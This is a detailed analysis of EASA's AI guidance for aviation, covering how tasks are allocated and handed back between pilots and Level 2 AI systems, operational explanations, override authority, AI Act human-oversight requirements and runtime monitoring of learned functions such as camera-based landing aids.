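Under Objective HF-09, EASA expects a 2B system to be able "to modify and/or to accept the modification of" the allocation pattern during operation. In practice, the system has to accept the pilot's changes, because Level 2 has a general requirement that the user can intervene. Read literally, the "or" in HF-09 would allow a system that changes the allocation by itself and rejects the pilot's changes.

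EASA compares the sharing of tasks between crew and system with how two pilots share work today. Airlines set the roles of "pilot flying" and "pilot monitoring" through their own policies and crew resource management, the methods crews use to coordinate and check each other. EASA expects the developers of collaborative systems to define the roles and tasks. Decisions that airlines now make, and can revise by changing a manual, would therefore move to the manufacturer and become part of the design.

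EASA also wants operators such as airlines to be able to tailor the system to their needs. It expects the allocation of tasks to suit the situation, for example when time is short or the crew is choosing an airport to divert to.

When tasks are reallocated in real time, EASA says that the user and the system both need to stay in the decision loop, and that each needs information about the other's situational awareness. In its example of a large adjustment, the pilot tells the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight. In its example of a small one, a pilot who is busy on the radio asks the system to perform a check.

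In both examples, a task moves from the pilot to the system. The same is true of one of EASA's general principles on tasks, under which a task previously allocated to the user can go to the system at a different time. HF-09 is worded broadly enough to cover a task moving from the system to the pilot, but EASA gives no example of this.

In the radio example, the pilot's earlier instruction still stands halfway through the flight, but the system can't make out a controller's transmissions through heavy static. The system should give the radio back, but HF-09 doesn't specify whether it may do so on its own initiative or must ask first, or whether it keeps the radio until the pilot accepts. HF-09 also doesn't cover an instruction that the system has acknowledged but not yet passed on. Human crews hand over control by having one pilot say "you have control" and the other confirm it aloud. An applicant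 could require something similar for each task, but HF-09 doesn't oblige it to.

HF-01 requires the system to have had data for long enough to build an accurate picture of the situation for each pattern it might work under. Neither HF-01 nor HF-09 requires the applicant to show that the pilot has had enough time to do the same before a task comes back to the pilot. Other objectives support the pilot's situational awareness, but they do not tie it to a change in the pattern.

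Objective HF-06, on abnormal situations, is the closest EASA comes to having a system give up its work. Under it, the system can recommend its own withdrawal or the suspension of its allocation scheme, and should make the user aware of the consequences. Either step would return all the system's tasks to the crew at once, which is a blunt response to a problem with one radio. The objective also assumes that the system still works well enough to make a recommendation.

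EASA's descriptions of the later texts do not show that it has filled the gap. Its notice for NPA 2025-07 sets out only the NPA's general aims. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists human-centric design considerations among the NPA's main subjects, and a rule on handing tasks back would fall under that subject. EASA's announcement of proposed Issue 03 does not mention reallocation at Level 2.

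In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says that a workable human role includes alerting, override and recovery. It also suggests that authorities ask whether that role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. These points call for some way for people to take tasks back, but they don't describe how the handover would work. This material summarizes much longer drafts, so an applicant with a 2B system should check the full human-factors provisions before concluding that the handover is still undefined.

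### Two worked cases

EASA's two Level 2 use cases, the auto-taxi system and Proxima, divide the work in different ways.

| | Auto-taxi | Proxima |
|---|---|---|
| AI level | 2A | 2B |
| System's tasks | Read back the clearance, plan the route, avoid obstacles, control thrust, steering and brakes | Configure the aircraft, enter navigation inputs, communicate, identify and manage failures |
| Crew's tasks | Check maps and conditions, approve the route, activate and monitor the system | Fly by hand (in the example scenario) and oversee Proxima |
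| Who may change the split | The crew, by overriding the system or switching it off | Proxima, by adjusting tasks in real time, and the pilot, who can override it |
| If the system cannot continue | Not described | Not described |

#### Boeing's auto-taxi system

The auto-taxi example assumes the usual two-person crew. After an aircraft leaves the runway at Seattle-Tacoma, the system drives it to the gate. The pilot who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors the system instead.

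Boeing divided the tasks using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that models an operation as feedback loops to identify control actions that could be unsafe. The resulting division covers air traffic control and airline operations as well as the crew and the system. The airline supplies accurate airport maps, the pilots make sure the current ones are in use, and the system determines its location so it can load the right map. Boeing also used STPA to split the radio work. The system reads back clearances, which concern what the aircraft will do, while the pilots tell the controller what the aircraft is doing now.

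The pilots also decide beforehand whether the expected conditions are suitable for auto-taxi. The list does not expressly assign anyone to notice when conditions become unsuitable along the way, for example if fog rolls in halfway to the gate. The pilots' general duty to oversee the system probably covers this, but a pilot can't see whether the fog has begun to affect the laser sensor.

It is also unclear whether the pilot must approve changes of route. The system must ask the pilot to approve a route before carrying it out. But when ground control changes the clearance during the taxi, EASA describes the system as processing the change, adjusting the route and reading the clearance back, and doesn't mention a new approval. If the approval rule applies to every route, the aircraft may have to stop and wait for the crew after each change, but if it applies only to the first, the crew could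 end up monitoring a route it never approved.

The crew can amend the route or take over, but the system can't decide to give the crew a new task, because the division of tasks is fixed. EASA describes how the system responds to obstacles, which it follows, goes around or stops for, and how the journey normally ends, with the aircraft stopped at the gate and the system off. It doesn't describe what happens if a sensor fails or the system loses track of its position, either of which could prevent it from carrying on.

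Stopping is the obvious response, and an aircraft on the ground can usually do it, but it may be unsafe if the tail is still over an active runway. Even in a safe place, the crew would need to know why the aircraft had stopped. They should wait if the system has stopped to let a vehicle pass, but take over the steering if it cannot continue. The two cases would look the same from the cockpit unless the designer made them look different.

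The STPA work would be a good place to settle this. The analysis was at an early stage when EASA published the case, and its later steps examine unsafe control actions and how they could arise. One such action could be the system releasing the steering before a pilot has taken it. The design may already help, because the aircraft's control systems move the pilots' controls to match the automation's commands. A pilot who takes over would then find the controls in roughly the right position.

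#### Proxima

EASA invented Proxima because it had found no compelling Level 2 example outside research. It describes the case as a first sketch of what Level 2B systems might do at their full potential, and the text still needs editing. The passage on expected benefits repeats a sentence about radio frequencies from a different use case. The scenario depends on the loss of the autopilot, but Proxima then monitors "the still functioning AP".

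EASA divides the work into four categories familiar to pilots: flying, navigating, communicating and managing the aircraft's systems. It deliberately chose scenarios in which the pilot is busy flying by hand, so Proxima does most of the other tasks.

Unlike the auto-taxi system, Proxima can start a change in task allocation itself. It follows what the pilot is doing and adjusts its support accordingly. It could estimate the pilot's workload or fatigue from eye movements, grip strength, sweat or brain activity. The pilot might therefore lose a task because of a sensor reading, without having asked for help. In principle, adjusting support also includes handing the task back when the pilot has time for it again, but EASA gives no example of this and no threshold for taking a task over or handing it back.

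In the Frankfurt scenario, a person takes over only one task, flying the aircraft, and takes it over from the autopilot rather than from Proxima. This kind of takeover is familiar, and Proxima's role is to make it easier.

Proxima could also fail on the same approach. The pilot, already flying by hand, would then have to take over the radio, the navigation inputs, the aircraft configuration and the handling of failures all at once. A pilot whose human colleague collapsed would face much the same problem, but an illness is unlikely to have the same cause as an autopilot failure, whereas Proxima and the autopilot might depend on the same faulty sensor. An applicant with a system like this should treat the combined failure as a separate degraded mode and work out which tasks the pilot could postpone.

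EASA says the air traffic controller's role stays "strictly identical" to current operations, but it also expects the controller to tell the pilot of any doubt about whether Proxima is working properly. This is an extra duty, even if a small one. It could be valuable if Proxima began to misread instructions, since the controller might be the first to hear the mistake. An applicant should therefore list the duty under CO-01, with the training it requires, and not assume that controllers will do it anyway.

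### Whether to call the system a teammate

EASA expects AI-based systems to "soon become teammates", and it called human–AI teaming a "groundbreaking concept" when it announced Issue 02. The idea of a teammate is useful to designers who want a machine to share work flexibly, because aircraft crews provide a well-tested model of how to do that. Much of what EASA expects of a 2B system resembles good crew behaviour. SafeTeam likewise treats the allocation of functions as a matter of "human-autonomy teaming".

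To avoid personifying AI, EASA uses "situation representation" for the machine's equivalent of a person's situation awareness. It still writes of "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, and under HF-03 it applies the human term to the machine, asking for a system that can modify its own "individual situation awareness". EASA also warns that human-like conversation can give users mistaken expectations of what a system can do.

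The US Federal Aviation Administration is stricter than EASA, and its 2024 roadmap for AI safety advises against personifying AI. The two positions are still close, because EASA also leaves the human accountable throughout Level 2. They differ over whether calling the human and the AI a team helps describe the design or leads people to misunderstand it.

Halldale reports a related objection from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable where people cannot understand or track their processing, and says the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. Nobody can inspect a human co-pilot's reasoning either, but captains trust their co-pilots because of licences, training and a shared sense of what a competent pilot would do. A learned function has none of these, so calling it a "teammate" does harm if it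 leads a crew to trust it in the same way.

Calling the system a "teammate" can mislead designers. A good human co-pilot who can't cope with the radio will say so, and will wait to do it until the captain isn't in the middle of a turn. A machine-learning function will do this only if someone has designed it to detect the problem, choose the moment and keep the task until then. Calling it a "tool" has the opposite weakness, since people don't expect a tool to reassign their work during an approach. Applicants can leave both words out of the concept of operations and describe who holds each task. An assessor can test "Proxima holds the radio until the pilot confirms taking it", but can't check "The team handles communication".

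## Giving the crew what they need to understand and overrule the system

In normal operation, a person often regains control by deciding to take it. For example, if the system starts configuring the aircraft too early, a pilot can stop it and do the job by hand, but only if they notice in time and understand enough to judge that the system is wrong. In Issue 02, EASA covers this through objectives on explanations (EXP-10 to EXP-17) and on the interaction between the user and the system (the HF series).

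### What an explanation should contain

EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for the information that helps end users understand how a system reached its results. It expects users to become less aware of the logic behind decisions as systems make more of them, and wants explanations to make up for this.

Under EXP-10, the applicant works out how much explanation is needed for each output that bears on a task shared with the user. A suggested radio frequency needs very little, because a pilot who has just heard the controller read out the frequency can check the suggestion from memory. Advice to divert to a particular airport needs more, because the pilot can't see the calculations of fuel, runway length and weather behind it.

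EXP-11 is about clarity. The user should perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it. EXP-12, on relevance, is more demanding, since the user must be able to judge from the explanation whether the decision was appropriate. EASA suggests that an explanation might include:

- the goal of the decision or action
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
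- the system's usual reasoning, such as the weight it gives to each factor
- the circumstances it took into account in this case
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

For the diversion advice, the data source could be the most useful thing to show the pilot. A pilot who sees that the system relied on a forty-minute-old weather report can compare that report with the radar. A list of weights might describe the calculation accurately but give the pilot nothing to check.

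EXP-13 covers the level of detail in an explanation, which EASA calls the "level of abstraction". A detailed explanation can help the user understand, but it takes effort to read and can slow the user down in a critical situation. A very short one is quick to read but may leave the user unsure what the system is doing. EASA therefore expects the level of detail to vary with the user's expertise, the time available and the user's trust in the system.

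The advice on trust is questionable. EASA reasons that users who trust the system might accept less detail, while those who don't might want more. That makes sense for getting users to accept the system's decisions, but it may be backwards for catching errors, because a pilot who trusts the system completely is the most likely to miss one. An applicant could display the facts that expose errors, such as the age of the data, at every level of trust and vary only the rest.

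Under EXP-14, users should be able to set the level of detail if the system allows customisation. The designer can also set a default, or let the system adapt the detail to the situation within limits fixed in advance. In a two-pilot cockpit, the applicant would have to decide whose preference applies and whether the setting carries over to the next crew.

EXP-17 requires the explanation to be valid, and EASA lists no means of compliance for this objective. It is probably the hardest of these objectives to meet. A system could recommend an airport because of a quirk in its training data, then display a sensible reason about runway length that had no influence on the result. The pilot would check the runway length, find it correct and accept bad advice. If the explanation were valid, a competent pilot would see that the reasoning was wrong. The applicant therefore needs evidence that the reasons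 shown are the ones that produced the output.

### When the crew should receive it

The applicant should define when explanations will be available (EXP-15), and users should be able to request more detail (EXP-16). EASA counts training as the first opportunity to explain the system. Pilots who have learned how a system works can often interpret its behaviour in flight without an on-screen message, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

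*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from Eurocontrol, places less weight on training. It argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow the reasoning of a complex AI system unless the system also provides explanations. The two positions are compatible if training covers the system's usual behavior and weaknesses, and the explanations cover what training can't, such as why the system has chosen a particular airport on a given flight.

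EASA wants the crew to be informed before the system takes an action that affects the conduct of the flight. In its example, the crew needs to know before a system lowers the undercarriage, because the extended wheels change the aircraft's performance. EASA adds that advance information could also avoid startling users and give them time to react. It leaves open whether the crew must acknowledge the message.

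EASA says nothing more about startle in this guidance, although it could determine whether an override works. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a sudden event can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, longer than the roughly 17 seconds the pilot in the earlier landing example had before reaching the ground. The paper describes a prototype for single pilots that directs their attention to the relevant instruments after such an event but leaves the pilot in charge.

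For other information, EASA bases the timing on whether the effects are short-term or long-term. The more a decision concerns immediate tactics, the earlier the user should be told about it, while strategic information can come as the system acts. The system can also explain a decision afterwards, for instance if the user asks or if the situation was too urgent to explain it sooner.

Urgent actions create a conflict. EASA says that real-time explanations bring no benefit when time is critical, but an urgent action usually has immediate effects, which calls for informing the crew in advance. The system can resolve this by announcing what it is about to do and explaining why after landing. "Gear coming down" takes a second to hear and gives the pilot a chance to object. An applicant that treats both the announcement and the reasons as "explanation" could withhold the information the pilot needs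 to veto the action.

### Building a shared picture of the situation

While an explanation covers one decision, objectives HF-01 to HF-03 concern the broader picture of the flight that the user and the system each have. Under HF-01, the system builds a representation of the environment, the aircraft and the end user's state, and predicts how these will change in the near future. The applicant therefore has to consider whether the system needs data about the pilot as well as the aircraft.

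Under HF-02, the system should support the user's situation awareness. EASA notes that a computer can monitor far more parameters than a person can, and expects users to turn to it for that reason. Because showing a pilot everything would not help, the system should select information that suits the phase of flight, the user's current tasks and the user's requests.

The pilot may end up checking the system against itself. If a camera-based function mistakes a taxiway for the runway, and the display that supports the pilot's awareness uses the same camera, the display will confirm the mistake. HF-02 doesn't require an independent source of information, but a pilot who is meant to catch the system's errors needs one, such as a view out of the window or a conventional navigation display.

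Under HF-03, the system should maintain a shared awareness that reflects the user's own and change its picture of the situation at the user's request. The pilot can then correct the system when it has missed something, but a mistaken pilot can also introduce an error. A pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is cleared to 5,000 feet instead of 6,000 could tell the system so, and the system would then have no reason to warn about the descent. A designer could avoid this by storing the pilot's correction beside the original data and continuing to display the difference. EASA also wants applicants to show in user trials that the system's picture represents the user's awareness, but agreement between the two doesn't show that either is correct.

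### Cross-checks, proposals and refusals

Pilots and controllers already use a "two-person rule" for some decisions, in which a colleague must check an action before it goes ahead. EASA notes that this reduces errors and keeps the colleague aware of what the first person is doing. HF-04 extends the practice to AI systems, which should be able to ask the end user to validate a decision when procedures require it. The system should choose a suitable channel for the request, such as a visual message when the pilot is listening to the radio.

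At Level 2A, HF-04 also gives the user a chance to veto decisions. Unlike an action that needs the user's validation, one subject only to a veto goes ahead if the user doesn't respond. In one of the Eurocontrol paper's examples, a digital assistant in a remote control tower performs repetitive tasks and can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. That saves work on a quiet day, but a controller dealing with an emergency might miss the chance to object. An applicant should therefore decide, for each action, what the system does when the user doesn't respond.

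Under HF-05, the system also checks the user. Stressed people in complex situations can fix on one solution and stop considering others, so EASA expects the system to monitor the user's actions, predict their results and propose a better plan if it finds one. It should describe the alternatives in practical terms such as time, workload and distance flown, and make its reasons available. The user can accept or reject the proposal, and the system has to "process and act upon" a rejection.

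"Act upon" could mean dropping the proposal for good, offering a different one or repeating the first a minute later. Repetition may be justified if fuel is running low, but it also adds to the workload that caused the problem. The applicant should therefore state what new information would allow the system to raise a rejected proposal again. A smaller problem is that EASA's guidance under HF-05 refers to EXP-05 for operational explainability, but EXP-05 is about monitoring inputs, so EXP-12 looks like the better reference.

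HF-08 adds that the system should be able to propose alternatives and support its positions. EASA says the user and the system can either work towards an agreement together or work separately and compare solutions when ready. The Eurocontrol paper's diversion assistant resembles the first approach, since the crew negotiates with it to find the best airport but remains in charge. Working separately takes longer but may catch more errors, because the pilot forms a view before seeing the system's answer.

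All these objectives apply at Level 2B, but EASA's wording is less clear about which also apply at 2A.

| Objective | What the system should do | Does it apply at Level 2A? |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own picture of the situation | Probably, since EASA refers to this picture at both levels |
| HF-02 | Support the user's awareness | EASA's wording names no level |
| HF-03 | Support a shared picture | Probably not, since EASA links sharing to collaboration |
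| HF-04 | Request cross-checks | Yes, EASA mentions 2A expressly |
| HF-05 and HF-08 | Propose and defend a better plan | Probably not, since EASA links argument to 2B |
| HF-07 | Alert the user to a poor decision | EASA's wording names no level |

For the uncertain entries, the colour coding in chapter D of Issue 02 takes precedence over these inferences.

### Warning the pilot about a poor decision

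HF-07 applies when time is short, such as during take-off, landing and emergencies. The system should detect a poor decision by the user, alert them and assist. In the steps EASA sets out, the system first recognises the time pressure from the phase of flight, how fast the user is operating the controls or stress in the user's voice. It then predicts the outcome of the decision, identifies a better option and communicates it in a form that fits the situation, early enough for the user to act.

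EASA accepts that people can judge a decision only by the information available to the person who made it and by the goals it had to serve. A decision can therefore be reasonable given what the pilot knows and still be wrong, because the pilot lacks data that the system has. An alert that supplies the missing fact, such as "tailwind 18 knots", would then be more useful than one that only criticises the decision, and the pilot can check a fact more quickly than an opinion.

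False alerts could make the function useless. Suppose 1 in 100 urgent decisions is poor, and the system detects 90% of the poor ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. In 10,000 decisions, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so fewer than one alert in six would be correct. Crews would soon learn to dismiss the alerts. EASA sets no limit on false alerts under HF-07, so the applicant has to propose one.

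It's less clear whether the system may do more than warn, but HF-07 is best read as permission to recommend. The stated objective is only to "alert and assist", and the steps end with the user carrying out the appropriate action. EASA does list a capability to "perform decision-making" by comparing the risks of different options, which, read alone, could allow the system to replace the pilot's decision with its own. A Level 2B system can still act on tasks already allocated to it, but a pilot's poor decision doesn't give it any more authority.

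### Voice interfaces

EASA expects AI to bring speech and gesture interfaces into cockpits and control rooms, and distinguishes two kinds of spoken interface. With natural language, users talk as they would to a colleague and have no commands to learn, but misunderstandings are more likely. Procedural language has a limited vocabulary and fixed syntax, like aviation radio calls. It makes errors easier to spot, but users must remember the commands.

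A system that uses natural language should acknowledge what the user wants and show how it has interpreted this, so that the user can spot a mistake (HF-10). It should also detect when the user has misunderstood it, for example when the user repeats a request or operates the wrong control, and resolve the problem (HF-11 to HF-13). EASA expects the system to take turns in conversation and keep quiet when the user is talking to someone else, unless it has a more urgent message (HF-14). Because human-like speech can make users overconfident in the system, it should also inform them of its capabilities and limits (HF-15).

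Under HF-21, users must be able to switch off natural speech and use another means of interaction. EASA considers a mute button insufficient, because information still has to reach the user. If the system detects that it can no longer interpret speech reliably, it should announce that it is about to suspend the voice interface and identify the alternatives to use. It should also confirm that the replacement is working and provide a way to return to speech later.

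This sequence is more complete than anything EASA provides under HF-09 for moving a task from the system to the pilot. It includes a warning before the change, a named alternative and confirmation that the alternative works. An applicant could use it as a template for returning tasks, but the confirmation would have to come from the pilot.

The guidance on degraded speech is inconsistent. EASA says in HF-21 that procedural language (fixed phrases) is not an alternative when noise or stress has degraded the natural-language interface, but in HF-23 it expects the system to switch to procedural language when performance is degraded. Which applies probably depends on the cause of the degradation. Fixed phrases help if the system recognises the words but misinterprets them, but they help much less if it can't recognise the words, and the pilot then needs a screen or buttons.

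A system that accepts gestures should ignore unintentional ones and shouldn't require one when the user's hands are occupied. HF-24 and HF-25 also allow the system to choose between voice, displays and touch based on the task and the user's workload, although the user should be able to override a proposed change. None of these channels is good as the only way to overrule the system. A pilot might have to shout "stop" in a noisy cockpit, perhaps under stress, and EASA expects speech recognition to fail in those conditions, so an override should also have a physical control.

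### Managing errors

CS 25.1302 already requires equipment to help crews manage their errors, apart from errors of skill in manual flying. EASA expects AI to change which errors people make. Errors of commission, in which users act on a wrong output without evaluating it, should become more likely from Level 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B. Users may also leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it. Slips become more significant too, because users have more outputs to acknowledge and approve, and a pilot may accept one by mistake.

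Under HF-26, the applicant should use simple interfaces, consistent terms and testing with a broad range of users to reduce errors caused by the design. In HF-27, which covers teamwork, EASA calls for "human-AI resource management", by analogy with crew resource management, and expects users to be able to see exactly which tasks belong to the system and which to them. If the system replaces a human colleague, the revised cross-checks should be at least as effective as those between two people, which is demanding because a colleague also notices things that no procedure lists.

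HF-28 to HF-30 cover the errors that still happen. The system should keep working despite them, give the user a chance to detect them and inform the user of them efficiently. EASA suggests that the system read an entry back before acting on it, explain what was wrong with it and let the user correct it by the same method or another. It should also log errors so that the designer can find patterns and improve the system.

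### Who prevails in a disagreement

At Level 2 the pilot's decision prevails over the system's, although EASA doesn't state this as a separate objective. It follows from the requirement that the user can intervene and from the user's right to reject a proposal under HF-05. For abnormal situations, EASA refers in HF-06 to the system acting on the user's "arguments". This is weaker than obeying an instruction, but the user's general power to intervene still applies.

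Error tolerance can undermine the crew's power to overrule the system. For example, a pilot might push the throttle forward after the system has set it to idle for a descent. The pilot may have seen another aircraft and want to stop descending, or may have knocked the lever by accident. Under HF-28, the system should perform "as intended despite human errors", which could lead a designer to filter out the movement or delay it while asking for confirmation. If the pilot moved the lever deliberately, this would block or delay the override.

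EASA's examples involve data entry, such as typing letters where the system expects numbers, and a short delay to check such entries usually does no harm. For controls that the pilot uses to intervene in flight, the applicant could let inputs take effect immediately and have the system flag any suspected error afterwards. That would sometimes let a mistake through, but the pilot could reverse it, whereas a blocked override could leave the pilot with no time to try again.

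### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what those people should be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Most items on the list have a counterpart in Issue 02.

| Ability required by Article 14 | Closest material in Issue 02 |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | HF-02 on awareness and HF-15 on the limits of voice systems |
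| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | ET-02 on over-reliance and the guidance on errors |
| Interpret its output correctly | EXP-11 on clarity and EXP-12 on relevance |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | HF-04 on cross-checks and the right to reject proposals under HF-05 |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | The power to intervene at Level 2 and SRM-02 on switching the function off |

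The last row fits least well. Under SRM-02, EASA says the user "may" have a way to switch off the learned function "when relevant", to avoid distraction. Article 14 treats stopping the system as a means of oversight, but a halt in a safe state suits a factory machine better than an aircraft in flight. If a function that controls speed stops during a descent, the aircraft is in a safe state only once a pilot or a backup system has taken over speed control. Article 14 doesn't describe that handover, so an aviation rule that copied the article would omit it too.

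The two texts also treat over-reliance differently. Under ET-02, an ethics objective, the applicant should ensure that the system bears "no risk" of creating it. No applicant could prove that, since people come to rely on a system that works well. Article 14 more realistically aims to keep people aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system. Waller's slides of November 2025 set EASA's ethics objectives beside several articles of the AI Act, including Article 14, and move over-reliance from ethics to human factors. That would make it easier to test, because an assessor can measure how often crews accept wrong outputs.

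EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Halldale lists transparency and human oversight among the challenges the proposal addresses, and AIN quotes EASA's aim to prepare for future requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming". The objectives in Issue 02 don't replace the NPA's own oversight provisions, so an applicant should check in particular whether those provisions guarantee the crew a way to stop the function and what state the aircraft must be in afterwards.

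EASA says in its September 2026 conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

EXP-12 rests on the assumption that a person who receives a relevant explanation can tell a good decision from a bad one. EASA doesn't support this with experimental results. It mainly discusses trust, and describes explanations as one of several factors that contribute to it, along with the user's experience and the system's reliability. It also notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't increase trust, though this may be the most valuable kind of explanation for oversight.

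Explanations can increase pilots' trust in a system while reducing the number of its errors they catch. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, pilots accept 78 of the right ones and reject 6 of the wrong ones, which makes 84 correct responses. With explanations, they accept 88 of the right ones but reject only 3 of the wrong ones, which makes 91. Overall performance improves, but the pilots catch half as many errors. If one of the missed errors could cause an accident, the design with explanations is worse, and an applicant that reported only the overall score would not notice.

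*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a Eurocontrol paper, sets out 165 human-factors requirements in eight areas and applies them to three prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for the control tower. The wider project used simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. The paper reports that the requirements suited prototypes at different stages of development and that the design teams accepted the approach. These findings are useful evidence about design, but they don't show that pilots who receive explanations catch more mistakes than pilots who don't.

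To test an explanation in a controlled trial, the applicant would give two comparable groups of crews the same scenarios, one group with the explanation and one without, and include some wrong outputs that the crews don't expect. The applicant would count the wrong outputs that crews caught and the right ones they rejected, and record how long each decision took. A third group could receive only the underlying facts, such as the age of the weather report. If that group caught as many errors as the group with the full explanation, and in less time, the longer explanation would be hard to justify during an approach.

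## Detecting when a learned function has reached its limits

A learned function can fail without any visible sign. When a low sun shines into its camera, a landing aid may draw a neat runway outline in the wrong place. EASA therefore expects the system itself to monitor whether it is working within its limits. Issue 02 has three objectives for this monitoring, two for what the crew should receive, and a means of compliance for data from outside the domain.

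### The three monitors

Under EXP-05, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the applicant trained and verified the model. EASA wants this monitor to cover both the range and the distribution of the inputs. A range is a pair of limits, such as a distance to the runway between 0.1 and 3 nautical miles. The distribution is how often different values and combinations of values occur. A picture taken at dusk, in light rain and from three miles out might fall within every limit even though the training data contained very few like it.

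Under EXP-06, the system should monitor whether its outputs stay within specified performance boundaries. This is difficult in flight because the correct output isn't available for comparison. A system that already had the runway's exact position wouldn't need a model to find it. The system can still check whether an output is plausible, for example whether the runway outline has a sensible shape, has jumped sideways since the last image or disagrees with satellite navigation.

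Under EXP-07, the system should indicate the level of confidence in each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty (EXP-04), and monitor whether that confidence stays at the specified level. Under EXP-08, the applicant adds the results of all three monitors to the data the system records.

EASA includes these objectives in its guidance on explanations for engineers and investigators, and expects that guidance to apply at every AI level. Even a Level 1A traffic display would need the monitors, although the rigour depends on how critical the display is. The objectives apply again whenever the applicant changes or reuses a model, whereas evidence for some other objectives can carry over from the earlier project. This makes sense because a retrained model can fail where the old one did not.

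### At the edge of the domain

In the safety assessment, the applicant has to consider what happens when data from outside the domain reaches the model, for instance because a sensor has failed or operating conditions have shifted. EASA expects the applicant to need one or more of the following:

- monitoring that detects the breach
- functions that allow the machine-learning part to keep delivering the intended behaviour outside the ODD
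- functions that keep the whole system safe outside the operational domain (OD)

Outside the ODD, the intended behaviour should continue, so something other than the model has to provide it. Outside the OD, EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its function and expects alerts and procedures to keep the operation safe. On this reading, leaving the ODD doesn't by itself return control to the crew. If a low sun blinds the landing aid's camera, conventional software could estimate the aircraft's position from satellite navigation while the pilots carry on as before. If visibility falls below the minimum for the whole system, the pilots need an alert and a procedure to follow.

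This works only if a substitute exists. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A designer who chose a neural network for that reason may have nothing to fall back on, in which case a person has to act at the edge of the ODD.

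An OD can be much wider than the ODD of a component operating within it. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a German Aerospace Center (DLR) drone project that tested a camera function for detecting people on a landing site. The OD allowed the drone to fly at up to 100 metres, but the person detector's ODD covered only 20 to 50 metres, because people look smaller from higher up. At 80 metres, the drone was within its OD, but its designers had no reason to trust the detector.

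### What must reach the crew

Under EXP-18, the end user's training and instructions should include procedures for handling the possible outputs of the ODD and confidence monitors. Leaving out the performance monitor in EXP-06 is probably an oversight, since a crew needs a procedure for an implausible runway position as much as for a low confidence score.

Under EXP-19, the end user should receive information about unsafe operating conditions so that they can take "appropriate corrective action in a timely manner". A message such as "outside domain" would not be enough on its own. Pilots also need procedures that specify whether to ignore the guidance, fly the approach by hand or go around.

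EXP-19 covers only unsafe conditions, and not every breach of the operational design domain is unsafe. If a backup takes over smoothly, the applicant could argue that conditions are still safe and the crew needs no message. However, the crew would then not know it was relying on the backup, and might continue an approach it would otherwise have abandoned. The applicant could use a quiet status indication in this case and reserve the alert for when the backup is also in doubt.

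Under the guidance on abnormal situations in HF-06, a Level 2B system should also diagnose whether it has stopped functioning, is producing inappropriate output, or could function but depends on unreliable information. EASA's example is a system that gives clearances to aircraft by voice and should detect that its transmitter has failed. The three monitors might all miss this failure, because the inputs could be normal and the clearances correct even though no aircraft is receiving them.

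### Monitoring a camera-based landing aid

EASA notes that monitoring a learned function's boundaries can be fairly simple when the inputs are categories or tables of numbers, as they are for many air traffic control tools. It is much harder for images, because a single picture contains millions of numbers and no list of limits on them separates a usable view of a runway from an unusable one.

Dario and colleagues, from French research institutes and the electronics company Thales, built three kinds of monitor for a neural network that finds the runway in a picture taken during landing. One checks that the aircraft is inside a cone-shaped approach path, which extends to 3 nautical miles from the runway and 4 degrees to either side, and that its roll, pitch and yaw are within limits. The position and attitude data would come from navigation sensors, so the check would still work if the camera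 failed. Engineers can verify such simple rules by conventional means. But in the experiment the monitor had no data on weather or lighting, so it could not have detected fog.

A range check can also cover only the conditions the applicant has listed. Werner addresses this with a method for specifying the operational design domain (ODD). The method described the ODD of a collision avoidance system in finer detail than earlier methods had.

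The next monitor detects out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those that differ from the training data. Following the DLR team, Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation (colour strength), entropy (a measure of complexity that falls when contrast is low) and the number of edges. They then set cut-offs at the extremes of each property's distribution. The monitor rejects any image with at least one property beyond its cut-off.

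Checking each property separately can miss odd combinations, such as a dark image with an unusual number of edges. Torens and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average of the training data, accounting for how the properties vary together. Neither method checks what the image shows, so a sharp, well-lit photograph of a taxiway could pass both. For images, EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, but if the discriminator is a trained model, the applicant has to verify a second learned function.

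The last monitor examines the network while it works. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in one of its late layers whenever it found a runway correctly in training, and grouped them into "boxes" that mark the usual ranges. If the values for a new image fall outside the boxes, the monitor rejects the result. This monitor looks for signs of an error, whereas the other two check for conditions in which errors are more likely.

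#### Calibrated confidence

The score that most object detectors give each result may be a poor confidence indication for EXP-04, because it is not necessarily a probability and neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers. A confidence indication is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 95% of outputs with 95% confidence are correct. EASA mentions calibration in its guidance on surrogate models, which stand in for slower engineering simulations, but EXP-07 and its means of compliance do not require it. An applicant could therefore specify a confidence limit of 0.9 without showing how often outputs with that confidence are correct.

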